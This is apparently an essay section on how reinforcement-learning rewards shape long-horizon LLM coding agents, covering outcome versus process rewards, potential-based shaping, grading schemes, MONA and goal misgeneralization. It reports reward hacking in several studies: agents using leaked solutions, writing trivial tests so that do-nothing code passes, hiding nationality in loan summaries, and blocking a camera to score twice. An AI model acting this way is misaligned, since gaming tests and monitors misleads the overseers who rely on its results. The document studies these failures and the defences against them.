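All of this concerns single answers, but Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested agents that search for information. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 problems solved 81 of 100 such questions within 64 attempts at each, against 77 for the base model. On a single attempt, it solved 33.5 per cent, against 36.3 per cent for the base model. On mathematics without search, which was not part of the training, both models solved 84.

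Zhai and colleagues describe this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence for that is slight. After training, the model solved five more questions and lost one it had solved before. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The base model also has a 53 per cent chance of failing all 64 attempts at a question it solves 1 per cent of the time. Their own explanation is that training shifted probability among strategies the model already had. The contrast with imitation is clearer. A copy of the model that learned from expert demonstrations of the same 200 problems solved only 73 of the questions and tried about a third as many different search sequences as the base model.

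In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put base and trained models in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained model acted better in only 46.8 per cent of situations in a programming task and 42.8 per cent in a grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3 and 65.7 per cent. After these mistakes, the trained model completed the programming task 38.5 per cent of the time, against 22.9 per cent for the base model. During training, reward for the whole programming task rose while the average quality of single steps fell slightly.

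Outcome rewards taught these agents to recover from errors over long stretches, but also to rely somewhat on having time to do so. When the agents were allowed fewer turns, the advantage they had gained from training shrank and sometimes became a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues report that varying the number of turns during training reduces this reliance.

The two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to when success depends on a long chain of steps. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.5, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 0.8 per step, it succeeds in about 1 attempt in 87. The second agent has no new skills, but in any realistic test it can do something the first one can't. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the apparent emergence of new abilities in this way. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that an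 agent can also gain such abilities while still making wrong steps, if those steps no longer ruin the attempt.

Nearly all these experiments used mathematics, puzzles, searches or short programs, so applying their findings to methods such as restructuring code is an extrapolation. They make it plausible that training could turn an agent that occasionally writes tests before a big change into one that usually does, provided the tests improve the result within the same episode. They give less reason to expect that training would teach an agent a method it never tries.

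### Why long objectives are hard to train on

Teaching an agent to look after a program for a year by rewarding its results would be slow, because it would need many attempts and each would take a year. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) considers a similar case, a model meant to maximise a company's profit over a year. A developer could let the model act for a year, then reward it according to the profit, but there isn't time to do this often. Running attempts in parallel helps only partly, because each round of training has to wait for the previous round's results. If 450 rounds went by before much improved, as in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the wait would be 450 years.

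In software, a developer could compress a year of work into hours by writing the year's requirements in advance and giving them to the agent one after another. Attempts would still be long and expensive, and one serious mistake could spoil the final result.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. In long software tasks, one wrong patch after hours of correct work reduces the reward to zero, and if every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gets no training signal. Sampling more attempts repeats all the setup work and often the same mistake. SPROUT instead saves the agent's conversation and the machine's whole file system after every turn, so the agent can return to an earlier point and continue differently.

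For each training task, the agent makes two independent attempts, and three further attempts branch off from each. If both original attempts fail, the agent reads the test feedback, chooses where to resume and writes a new first move. The training data leave out this review, so that the model learns to make the corrective move without seeing the feedback. When a branch succeeds, training can also credit the steps it inherited from the original attempt, including useful early work that first ended in failure.

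Liu and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.8-27B in this way and compared it with standard GRPO on the same tasks:

| Tasks solved (per cent) | Before training | Standard GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| DeepSWE | 37.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 64.0 |

Each training step took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77. Standard GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, so training on results does not reliably help even with the results it is meant to improve.

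SPROUT's gains depend on more than the final reward. In a separate test without training, the branching procedure let GPT-5.6 Luna solve 85.8 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks. The figure fell to 53.1 per cent when the agent saw only whether an attempt had passed, not which tests had failed, and to 49.6 per cent when it resumed without a new first move. Software tests can provide this detailed feedback, but no similar test shows whether a reorganisation in April caused poor results in October.

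Another response is to predict the result without waiting for it. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, ended each training attempt by turn 40 and had a language model score it against criteria written for the task. A stronger model had written the criteria by comparing earlier attempts whose results were known. An agent trained on these scores solved 51.6 per cent of unseen software tasks, compared with 49.7 per cent for one trained on complete attempts and real test results, and 44.5 per cent before training. Its training used 52.7 per cent fewer tokens, not counting the earlier attempts needed to write the criteria.

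The margin over ordinary training is small, and the published error ranges cover only variation between test runs, not between training runs. The scores were also a rough guide to the real outcome. When two attempts ended differently, the scores ranked them correctly 60.9 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest that the scores help partly because they distinguish between attempts even when all of them fail. Real results gave no signal for 34.3 per cent of groups, whereas the judge left only 9.9 per cent unranked.

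Predicted rewards could in principle give credit for preparation whose benefit comes much later, but the criteria in this experiment would have done little of that. Among 1,891 of the group's criteria from a related experiment, nearly all concerned diagnosis, editing or checking, and 0.3 per cent concerned risks other than whether the code worked. A developer who wanted to reward maintainability would need criteria based on what happened over a long series of changes, and those data are expensive to collect.

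Carlsmith discusses a version of the idea that extends beyond the episode, in which a supervisor rewards short-term behaviour according to whether it seems likely to lead to the desired long-term result. If that worked, the model might come to aim at the long-term result itself. It might instead learn to satisfy the supervisor's assessments, which are noisier than the actual consequences. MONA, a training method that relies on approval of individual steps, similarly separates what the supervisor foresees from what the model's reward depends on.

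Such training might not require a model with long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and doesn't know how, but can recognise a good next step. A model that cares only about approval for its next suggestion could guide that person to the goal. The clinics' company could likewise reward a proposal to split the file if an experienced programmer judged that it would save work by October. This approach fails for methods whose value the programmer can't recognise. Carlsmith also thinks that training on longer episodes makes a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode, though he says this view rests partly on an intuition he finds hard to justify.

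### Learned means and means worked out on the spot

An agent can also arrive at a means without any training on it. For example, if someone tells it that eight changes are coming, it might estimate the hours and decide that tests are worth writing, all while its parameters stay the same. A means learned in training is stored in the parameters, so the agent doesn't have to reason its way to it each time. That makes the means quick and dependable in familiar circumstances but possibly wrong in new ones.

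An agent that writes tests from habit and one that works out their benefit can behave the same way in a single task. The difference appears when tests are no longer worthwhile, because the habitual agent will keep writing them. An agent that works out the benefit could even choose a method that was useless in all its training tasks, if that method would help with the current one.

Many cases will be mixed, because training can reinforce a way of reasoning as well as a particular action. An agent rewarded for successful projects might learn to list alternatives before it starts, and then find a means that training never rewarded. It is uncertain how far such procedures carry over to new problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems learned through reinforcement to solve problems of three to five parts, but a model that knew the individual operations and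 had never seen them combined did not improve at all. The second result conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

If a method's benefits take longer to appear than the longest training episode, outcome rewards can't have taught the agent that the method works. An agent that uses it must have learned it from text, demonstrations or a supervisor's forecasts, carried it over from shorter tasks, or worked it out for itself.

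## Rewarding good practice, results or approval

When a method's benefits appear only after the training episode has ended, a developer who wants the agent to learn it has to reward something earlier. Suppose the clinics' agent splits the overgrown file in April. The company could immediately reward any improvement in a tidiness score. It could wait until December and reward the agent for how well the year's changes went. Or it could ask an experienced programmer in April how useful the split is likely to be, and base the reward on her answer. The December reward is an outcome reward. The other two are *process rewards*, which depend on how the agent worked, but only the one based on the programmer's answer also depends on the likely result.

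A tidiness score takes almost no computation, gives the same result every time, and applies to every attempt, including those that fail. Programmers have learned over decades which habits keep code manageable, and a score lets the agent benefit from that experience without thousands of year-long attempts of its own. A company that already knows the right practice and can measure it wastes time by waiting for results.

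The company wants later success, and rewarding it lets the agent learn methods that no programmer has thought of. The reward also stops favouring a method when the method stops helping.

The programmer's forecast arrives as early as the tidiness score, and she can allow for circumstances that no formula includes, such as a plan to scrap the program. She can also give credit for a question to the clinics, which changes no code at all. The three signals therefore treat the same actions quite differently:

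| Action | Tidiness score | Later success | Programmer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the file with many changes ahead | rewarded | rewarded, months later | rewarded |
| Splitting it just before the program is scrapped | rewarded | not rewarded | not rewarded, if she knows the plan |
| Asking the clinics what will change next | not rewarded | rewarded, if the agent ever tries it | rewarded |
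| A useful change whose point no programmer sees | rewarded only by luck | rewarded | not rewarded |
| Writing tests so easy that any code passes | rewarded, if they look neat | rewarded, if success means passing them | rewarded only if she misses the problem |

### Lessons from paying employees

Economists have compared similar options for human workers. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

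Their formula for the best rate of pay takes this loss into account. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, it reduces to

α = B₁ − d × B₂.

Here α is the pay per unit of measured work, B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an hour of tidying is worth 1 to the company and an hour of tests and questions is worth 3. If an hour of tidying displaces 12 minutes of the other work, the best rate is 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. If it displaces half an hour, the best rate is −0.5, and the company should discourage tidying. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the job.

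The argument applies equally to measures of practice and partial measures of results. Rewarding an agent for passing today's tests will lead it to neglect work that helps only with next month's change.

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, explains when an employer should pay by results. The evidence often showed that employers did this no less in uncertain conditions, or even more, although standard theory predicted less because workers dislike having their pay depend on luck. Prendergast argues that in settled conditions an employer knows what the worker should do, and can order it and check. In uncertain conditions the worker may know better, so the employer leaves the choice to the worker and pays by results to keep the worker from simply choosing whatever is most pleasant. A coding agent that has just read every file may know better than the company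 which change would help, which favours rewarding results.

Only part of this applies to trained models. Measured work still displaces unmeasured work, because every command an agent uses for tidying comes out of the same budget. Risk aversion doesn't carry over, at least in the economists' sense, because a model in training can't turn down a job or ask for higher pay when the reward is uncertain. Noisy results still mean that training needs many more attempts.

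An employee also already has wants, and can work out how to earn a bonus as soon as the employer announces it. Training instead strengthens whatever the model happened to do before a reward, so a model may take a long time to discover either the intended response or a way of cheating. Prendergast's worker also already knows which actions work, whereas a coding agent may know the code thoroughly without knowing which habits lead to good results over a year. Rewarding results therefore has to help such an agent learn which habits work, as well as motivate it.

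### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress early without changing which behaviour is best. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, that estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent at least as much.

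The extra rewards over a whole episode, each discounted to the start, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If the developer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change this number because it depends on the starting state. Whichever policy was best without the extra rewards is therefore still best with them. In an endless task, the last term shrinks to zero, so the result is the same.

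If the potential is 10 for tidy code and 0 for untidy code, and γ is 0.9, an agent earns 9 for tidying the booking program. If it then makes a mess, it loses 10 one step later, which is 9 when discounted to the start, so the cycle earns nothing. If it leaves the code tidy instead, it loses 1 at every later step. Over an endless future, these discounted losses also add up to 9.

If the company instead gives an ordinary bonus of 10 whenever the agent turns untidy code into tidy code, an agent that tidies once earns 10. One that keeps alternating between making a mess and cleaning it up earns 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 53. Ng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a learner riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. They also proved that any extra reward that depends on the states and actions but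 isn't potential-based will change the best policy in some environment.

An ordinary bonus can mislead even an agent that never cheats. In the earlier example, restructuring the program before a single remaining change lost 4 hours, and a bonus worth 5 hours would make that loss look like a gain of 1. If the restructured program instead had a potential of 5, without discounting, the agent would receive 5 for restructuring and lose 5 when the program was retired, so the net loss would still be 4.

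The guarantee is a drawback for the clinics' company because shaping can help an agent find the best policy sooner, but the underlying reward still determines which policy is best. If that reward covers only the current change, splitting the file in April is still a loss. To change that, the company would have to extend the reward to later changes, or add a bonus that alters the best policy and risk rewarding the wrong thing.

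Shaping also has no effect on plain GRPO, which compares whole attempts at the same task. All the attempts start from the same code, so without discounting, shaping changes each attempt's total reward by −Φ(s₀) and leaves the differences between them the same. Shaping can only help a training method that assigns credit to individual steps.

### Better solutions among those that work

Another way to limit the damage from a quality reward is to apply it only to attempts that have already succeeded. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* with a method called Gagar. Ordinary training on test results gives every passing attempt in a group the same credit, whether the agent fixed the cause of a problem or hid it with special cases. Gagar keeps the total credit for passing attempts the same but gives more of it to the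 better ones.

The starting advantage is Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄, where Rᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and R̄ is the share of attempts that passed. A second language model then inspects the whole group. It can open the files and run checks of its own, and it gives each passing attempt a quality factor fᵢ between 0 and 1. The new advantage of a passing attempt is

Aᵢ* = (1 − R̄) × fᵢ / f̄,

where f̄ is the average factor among the passes. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass starts with an advantage of 0.75 and each failure with −0.25. Factors of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2 turn the four passes into about 1.02, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.20. They still add up to 3, and the failures keep their −0.25. However tidy a failed attempt is, it gains nothing.

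Dong and colleagues compared Gagar with training on test results alone, using a 310-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the score of the model trained on test results alone fell from 58.5 per cent after 20 training steps to 50.2 per cent after 28, when the researchers stopped the run. The Gagar model scored 62.2 per cent at step 28 and peaked at 63.4 per cent at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems in existing code, the model trained on test results alone levelled off at about 59 per cent, while the Gagar model reached 62.5 per cent at step 52.

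The 12-point gap at training step 28 is partly due to the comparison run's collapse. Gagar's best score is about 5 points higher than the comparison run's 58.5 per cent at training step 20, but it came after more training. The grader also cancels the reward for solutions copied from leaked answers, so some of the gain may come from catching those. Still, rewarding quality evidently didn't make the model worse at solving tasks. At training step 28, the Gagar model also took fewer steps per DeepSWE task than the comparison model (111.6 against 132.3), whose attempts kept getting longer and hit the length limit more often.

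Keeping the total credit constant seems to matter. When the researchers reduced the credit for weaker passing attempts without giving the difference to better ones, failures outweighed successes in the update. The model's attempts more than doubled in length over 30 steps, and its DeepSWE score was 56.2 per cent at step 28.

Claude Opus 5 judged anonymised solutions to 30 tasks and gave the Gagar model an average quality score of 4.03 out of 5, against 3.70. But it used the same five criteria as the training grader, so the result shows that the model learned what the grader rewards. It doesn't establish whether the code is easier to extend. The pass rates don't establish this either, because they come from later steps of training on separate tasks, and nobody made further changes to the same programs.

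The criteria might even discourage preparation, because they favour small changes that stay within the request. The grader marks down unrelated refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and gives the lowest tier, a factor of 0.2, to any attempt with a confirmed unrequested rewrite. If the clinics ask for text reminders and the agent also splits the file, it could lose most of its credit, however much work the split saves later. That may suit developers who review each change, but it makes Gagar a poor test of whether quality rewards teach agents to prepare for later work.

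### When the measure becomes the target

Gagar relies on the tests to separate successes from failures, and on the grader to rank the successes. Both are subject to *Goodhart's law*, which in its popular version holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

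Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens, all of which could affect a tidiness score. The score may contain noise, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing lucky ones. If half the variation is noise, code that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. The link between score and quality may fail at extremes. Functions of 20 lines are easier to follow than functions of 200, but two-line functions scatter the logic across hundreds of places. The score may also accompany quality without causing it. Good programmers may write short functions because they understand the problem, but shortening someone else's functions won't supply that understanding. Finally, the agent may game the score, for example by moving untidy code into a file that the scoring program skips.

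In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) examines how such problems arise in training Alibaba's Qwen models to write code. The team considers whether a reward can be used at scale, how much of the user's intent it covers, and whether it still works as the model gets better at exploiting it. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Judgements by language models cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert review covers a lot and is hard to fool, but there aren't enough experts to use it at scale.

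Tests turned out to be easier to pass without solving the task than that summary suggests. In one set of training attempts, agents found and used parts of the official solution 4.3 per cent of the time, even though the team had removed later versions of the code from the project history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. The attempts that used the solution passed 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent overall, so ordinary training would have encouraged the practice.

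The team then added a monitor that reviewed the agent's commands, file accesses and network use, and penalised suspicious shortcuts. Another agent regularly looked for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. Average results on three benchmarks changed as follows:

| Share of attempts (per cent) | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
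| Passed in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The improvement in honest passes is large, but the same monitor was used in training and to classify passes as honest, so the top row would include any passes that used a trick it didn't detect.

Judges based on language models also had problems. When models judged web pages from the source code and screenshots, the trained model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. A judge that clicked through the running page avoided this. For whole programs written from scratch, the team built an evaluating agent and checked whether the version it rated highest, out of up to four, was the one that passed the most tests. With the best instructions, the two matched 67.4 per cent of the time. The evaluator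 sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. Adding more rules to the instructions lowered the match rate to 59.6 per cent.

*The Verification Horizon* treats users as the most faithful judges. Training on the reactions of professional engineers raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent, compared with ordinary training on the same conversations. But after the opening request, 76.6 per cent of the engineers' messages contained no clear verdict, 20.0 per cent were negative and 3.5 per cent were positive. Users are also likely to react to what they can see now, and may not notice for months that the code has become hard to change.

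The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep rebuilding the checks. For the clinics' company, this weakens the case for a tidiness score more than the case for rewarding results. But rewarding results gives less protection than it seems to, because the company has to measure whether the program kept working all year, and a capable agent may influence that measurement.

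### MONA: approval instead of later reward

The hardest tricks to catch involve several steps, each of which looks acceptable. An agent can write weak tests in April and pass them easily in October, and a monitor that watches for forbidden commands won't flag either step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which aims to remove the incentive for such plans so that nobody has to detect them.

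MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward r_I and for an approval reward r_A, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In each state s, training looks for the action a with the highest sum:

π(s) = argmaxₐ [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ].

Later rewards don't count, as if the discount factor γ were zero. Any foresight the training adds must come from the overseer, who judges whether the action seems useful without seeing how it turned out.

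Under the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues, an agent in ordinary training can have an incentive to make the April tests easy, because a path leads from writing them through the October test results to its utility. MONA removes this path by excluding the October results from the utility for the April action. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a poor action look promising.

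MONA's approval resembles the potential Φ in shaping, since both act as forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with a perfect forecast, an agent that looks one step ahead acts as well as the best long-term planner. When the forecast is wrong, the errors cancel in shaping because later rewards still count, so the agent can eventually learn that the developer was mistaken, but nothing in MONA corrects them.

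#### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct. By design, the score did not reflect whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was based on the share of the agent's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character, and the test score counted for a tenth as much. The researchers trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and repeated each kind of training ten times. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

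Both kinds of training used the same rewards, but ordinary training also counted the reward for the code towards the test-writing step. Suppose broad tests score 0.9 and the code passes 70 per cent of them, while trivial tests score 1 and the code passes them all. With test scores weighted by 0.1 and the length penalty left out, the totals in ordinary training are 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 for the broad tests and 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 for the trivial ones, which strongly favours the trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step using only the 0.09 and 0.10.

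After 300 to 400 training steps, both models wrote better code, though the ordinarily trained one already tended to write narrower tests. On a problem about capitalising words, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA model included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained model was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list, the MONA model did so, but the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. That code passed every test and was eight characters shorter than the correct answer, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016. Later, the ordinarily trained model settled on repeating one test and always returning the same value.

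Although the ordinarily trained model earned higher training rewards, the MONA model did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both had tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

As in the hide-and-seek experiment, outcome rewards taught the model an indirect method, but this one is useless to the developer. The model learned that writing easy tests would make its next task easier. Outcome rewards could also teach an agent to write tests that catch real errors, if success depended on something the agent couldn't alter. MONA prevents both kinds of learning. Its approval didn't depend on coverage, so the model wasn't rewarded for broad tests either, and the variety in its tests must have come mostly from habits it already had.

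Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in a loan-approval task and a grid world. In the loan task, the ordinarily trained model hid applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. In the grid world, the ordinarily trained agent blocked a camera so that it could score twice.

#### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the safest version, she asks whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself. This is restrictive because she has to know how to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for her to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, because people can recognise a good plan more easily than they can make one. She could also consult a research team or a prediction market, though she would then have to worry about the incentives their forecasts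 create.

Using real consequences brings the problem back. In one variant, the researchers had an unchanging copy of the model finish each loan application and used its result as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries that steered the copy towards the rewarded answer. It might therefore be a mistake for a developer to base approval scores for code on how well each reorganisation turned out. The scores would become more accurate, but they would also reward any trick that improved the measured result.

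There is little follow-up work so far. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the grid-world experiment and checked the original team's released data. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. This confirms the published result from the same data, but it isn't a new full-scale replication.

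Heath also replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that can hardly do the task may also be unable to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The learned approval also combined a model that predicted intended behaviour with one that predicted cheating. Training the second model requires examples of cheating, but MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise any.

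#### What the agent doesn't learn

The drawback of MONA is that it doesn't train the agent to use means whose value the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later understood how good it was. An overseer would not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

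The loss depends on how often the overseer can't understand why a good method is good. A programmer can readily see the point of tests, a reorganisation or a question to the clinics, even if she wouldn't have thought of it. The agent can also explain its reasons before she judges, which widens the range of methods she can approve but gives the agent a chance to talk her into bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues show that MONA can do better than copying an expert. If approval reflects how well the expert would do after each action, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. Prendergast's argument for paying by results is strongest when the agent knows something the overseer can't check even after an explanation, and those are exactly the cases where MONA gives up the benefits of rewarding results.

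In return, the company doesn't have to recognise every harmful plan that spans several steps. In Go, the rules define winning perfectly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In the booking program, if excellent results follow a strange change, the change might be brilliant, or the agent might have found a way to make the results look excellent. If the company can't tell which, it may be worth losing some brilliant changes.

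Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice most cheating and correct the reward. They also note that MONA can't prevent an agent from cheating within one step, for example by writing code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers. A model may also pursue a long-term trick for reasons it acquired elsewhere, since MONA only removes the incentive from this training.

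Developers can choose an intermediate setting, counting rewards from the next few steps and using approval for everything beyond. In the grid world, this tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely as the horizon grew. Developers also decide what counts as a step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making it no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the clinics' agent, a step could be one complete change to the program. The company would reward the change if it passed tests the agent hadn't written, and add the programmer's forecast of how much easier or harder it would make later changes. Splitting the file in April could then earn a reward that month if the programmer expected it to help.

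## Subgoals a task requires, and subgoals that outlive their use

The clinics' agent can make the October change without having split the file in April, so it has to judge whether the split is worthwhile. A locked door on the only route to a goal is a simpler case, because the agent needs the key to succeed and doesn't have to judge whether getting it is worthwhile. An agent that fails such a test is unlikely to do well with optional subgoals.

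### Keys with and without a door

Arghal and colleagues gave this test to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time, up to a limit of 30. It picked up the key by stepping on its square and opened the door by standing next to it while holding the key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and on average 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal.

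The prompt made this easier by explaining what keys do, instructing the model to fetch the key first if a door blocked the way, and including an example maze. The result therefore shows that the model could carry out a subgoal described to it, but not that it could come up with one. It also helped that the model could see the whole maze. When the researchers hid the squares that the agent had not yet come near, both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking doubled back needlessly and headed for known dead ends. A coding agent sees only the files it opens, so its situation is closer to the maze with hidden squares.

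In the maze with a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, but its success rate hardly changed, and it still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of all runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 per cent went towards the key. That share is less striking given that fewer than 3 per cent of the model's moves were non-optimal, and that in open space about half of all random moves would bring an agent closer to the key.

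Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would take each route about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key present and 75.5 per cent without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, a difference that small could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys mean progress, as they do in many games, and that this association competes with the instructions. The prompt is another possible cause, because it explained keys and doors at length even when the maze had no door.

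### When an easier subgoal comes first

A task may also require the agent to complete two subgoals in a particular order. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *decision models*, which choose from a list of options and give each a probability instead of writing text. Three of the six systems were dedicated decision models: JEV, Decider v1.2 and GPT Decisions. The others were general language models answering the same questions with reasoning turned off. These were GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, which counted as two systems because its answers were read out in two ways.

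The tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls with text commands. Some tasks required putting two objects in the same place, in either order. Others required cleaning, heating or cooling an object and then putting it somewhere. The rates below for these fixed-order tasks combine the published results for all three kinds.

| Tasks completed (per cent) | Either order | Fixed order |
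|---|---|---|
| JEV | 70.8 | 14.7 |
| Decider v1.2 | 83.3 | 41.2 |
| GPT Decisions | 62.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 79.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, constrained | 75.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.5 | 8.8 |

The individual rates are rough because each model attempted each task only once. On a second set of tasks, GPT-6 Luna completed 76.5 per cent of those with two objects, about twice its rate on the first set. But all six models again did worse when the order was fixed.

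Heating a mug also involves different commands from moving two pencils, so the table alone doesn't show that the order caused the failures. A more controlled experiment used 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. It could put the object down in one move, but that would leave the task unfinished. When the goal was to put a heated mug on the table, for example, JEV gave 63.8 per cent of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6 per cent to moves towards the required change. When the researchers shortened the goal to heating the mug and changed nothing else, those figures became 2.5 and 77.6 per cent. The other five systems shifted in the same direction.

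Liu and colleagues conclude that the models know the required step but are drawn to the easier one. The experiment shows that the models can heat a mug, but not that they understand why heating has to come first, because the shortened goal has only one part. Some of the results from adding hints do support the researchers' conclusion. A general reminder to consider dependencies changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. Adding an example explaining that the mug must be heated before it goes on the table helped some systems more, but JEV still usually failed, with its success rate rising only from 19.0 to 24.1 per cent.

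These were small or specialised systems that chose each move without writing out any reasoning, so a large coding agent that plans before acting may do much better. But an agent could still make a similar error in the booking program. If text reminders need phone numbers in a new format, it might write the reminder feature immediately and leave the old numbers unconverted.

JEV scored the usefulness of actions more accurately when it had the whole record of an attempt than when it had only the record up to each action. In one attempt, an agent put an unheated mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. With the partial record, JEV scored the early placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. With the whole record, it scored the early placement 0.60 and opening the microwave 0.76.

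Liu and colleagues used such scores and the final results to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It completed 86.8 per cent of the fixed-order tasks, far more than JEV itself could. Much of this ability can come from rewarding results alone. In earlier work they use for comparison, a model of the same size trained only on results completed 84.5 per cent of the cleaning tasks, 78.2 per cent of the heating tasks and 59.7 per cent of the cooling tasks. The success rates don't show whether the trained models work out that the mug needs heating or have learned to go to the microwave first.

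### How a means can become an end

A game with keys and chests shows what can go wrong when training teaches an agent to seek a means to an end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent from scratch in mazes where each key opened one chest and only opening chests earned reward. With K keys and C chests, the agent could open at most min(K, C) chests.

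The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key lets the agent open another chest, so collecting all the keys is a good policy. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, such as 10 keys and 5 chests, where the last 5 keys are useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues write that it learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this objective may have been easier to learn because the agent got feedback on it more often than on opening chests.

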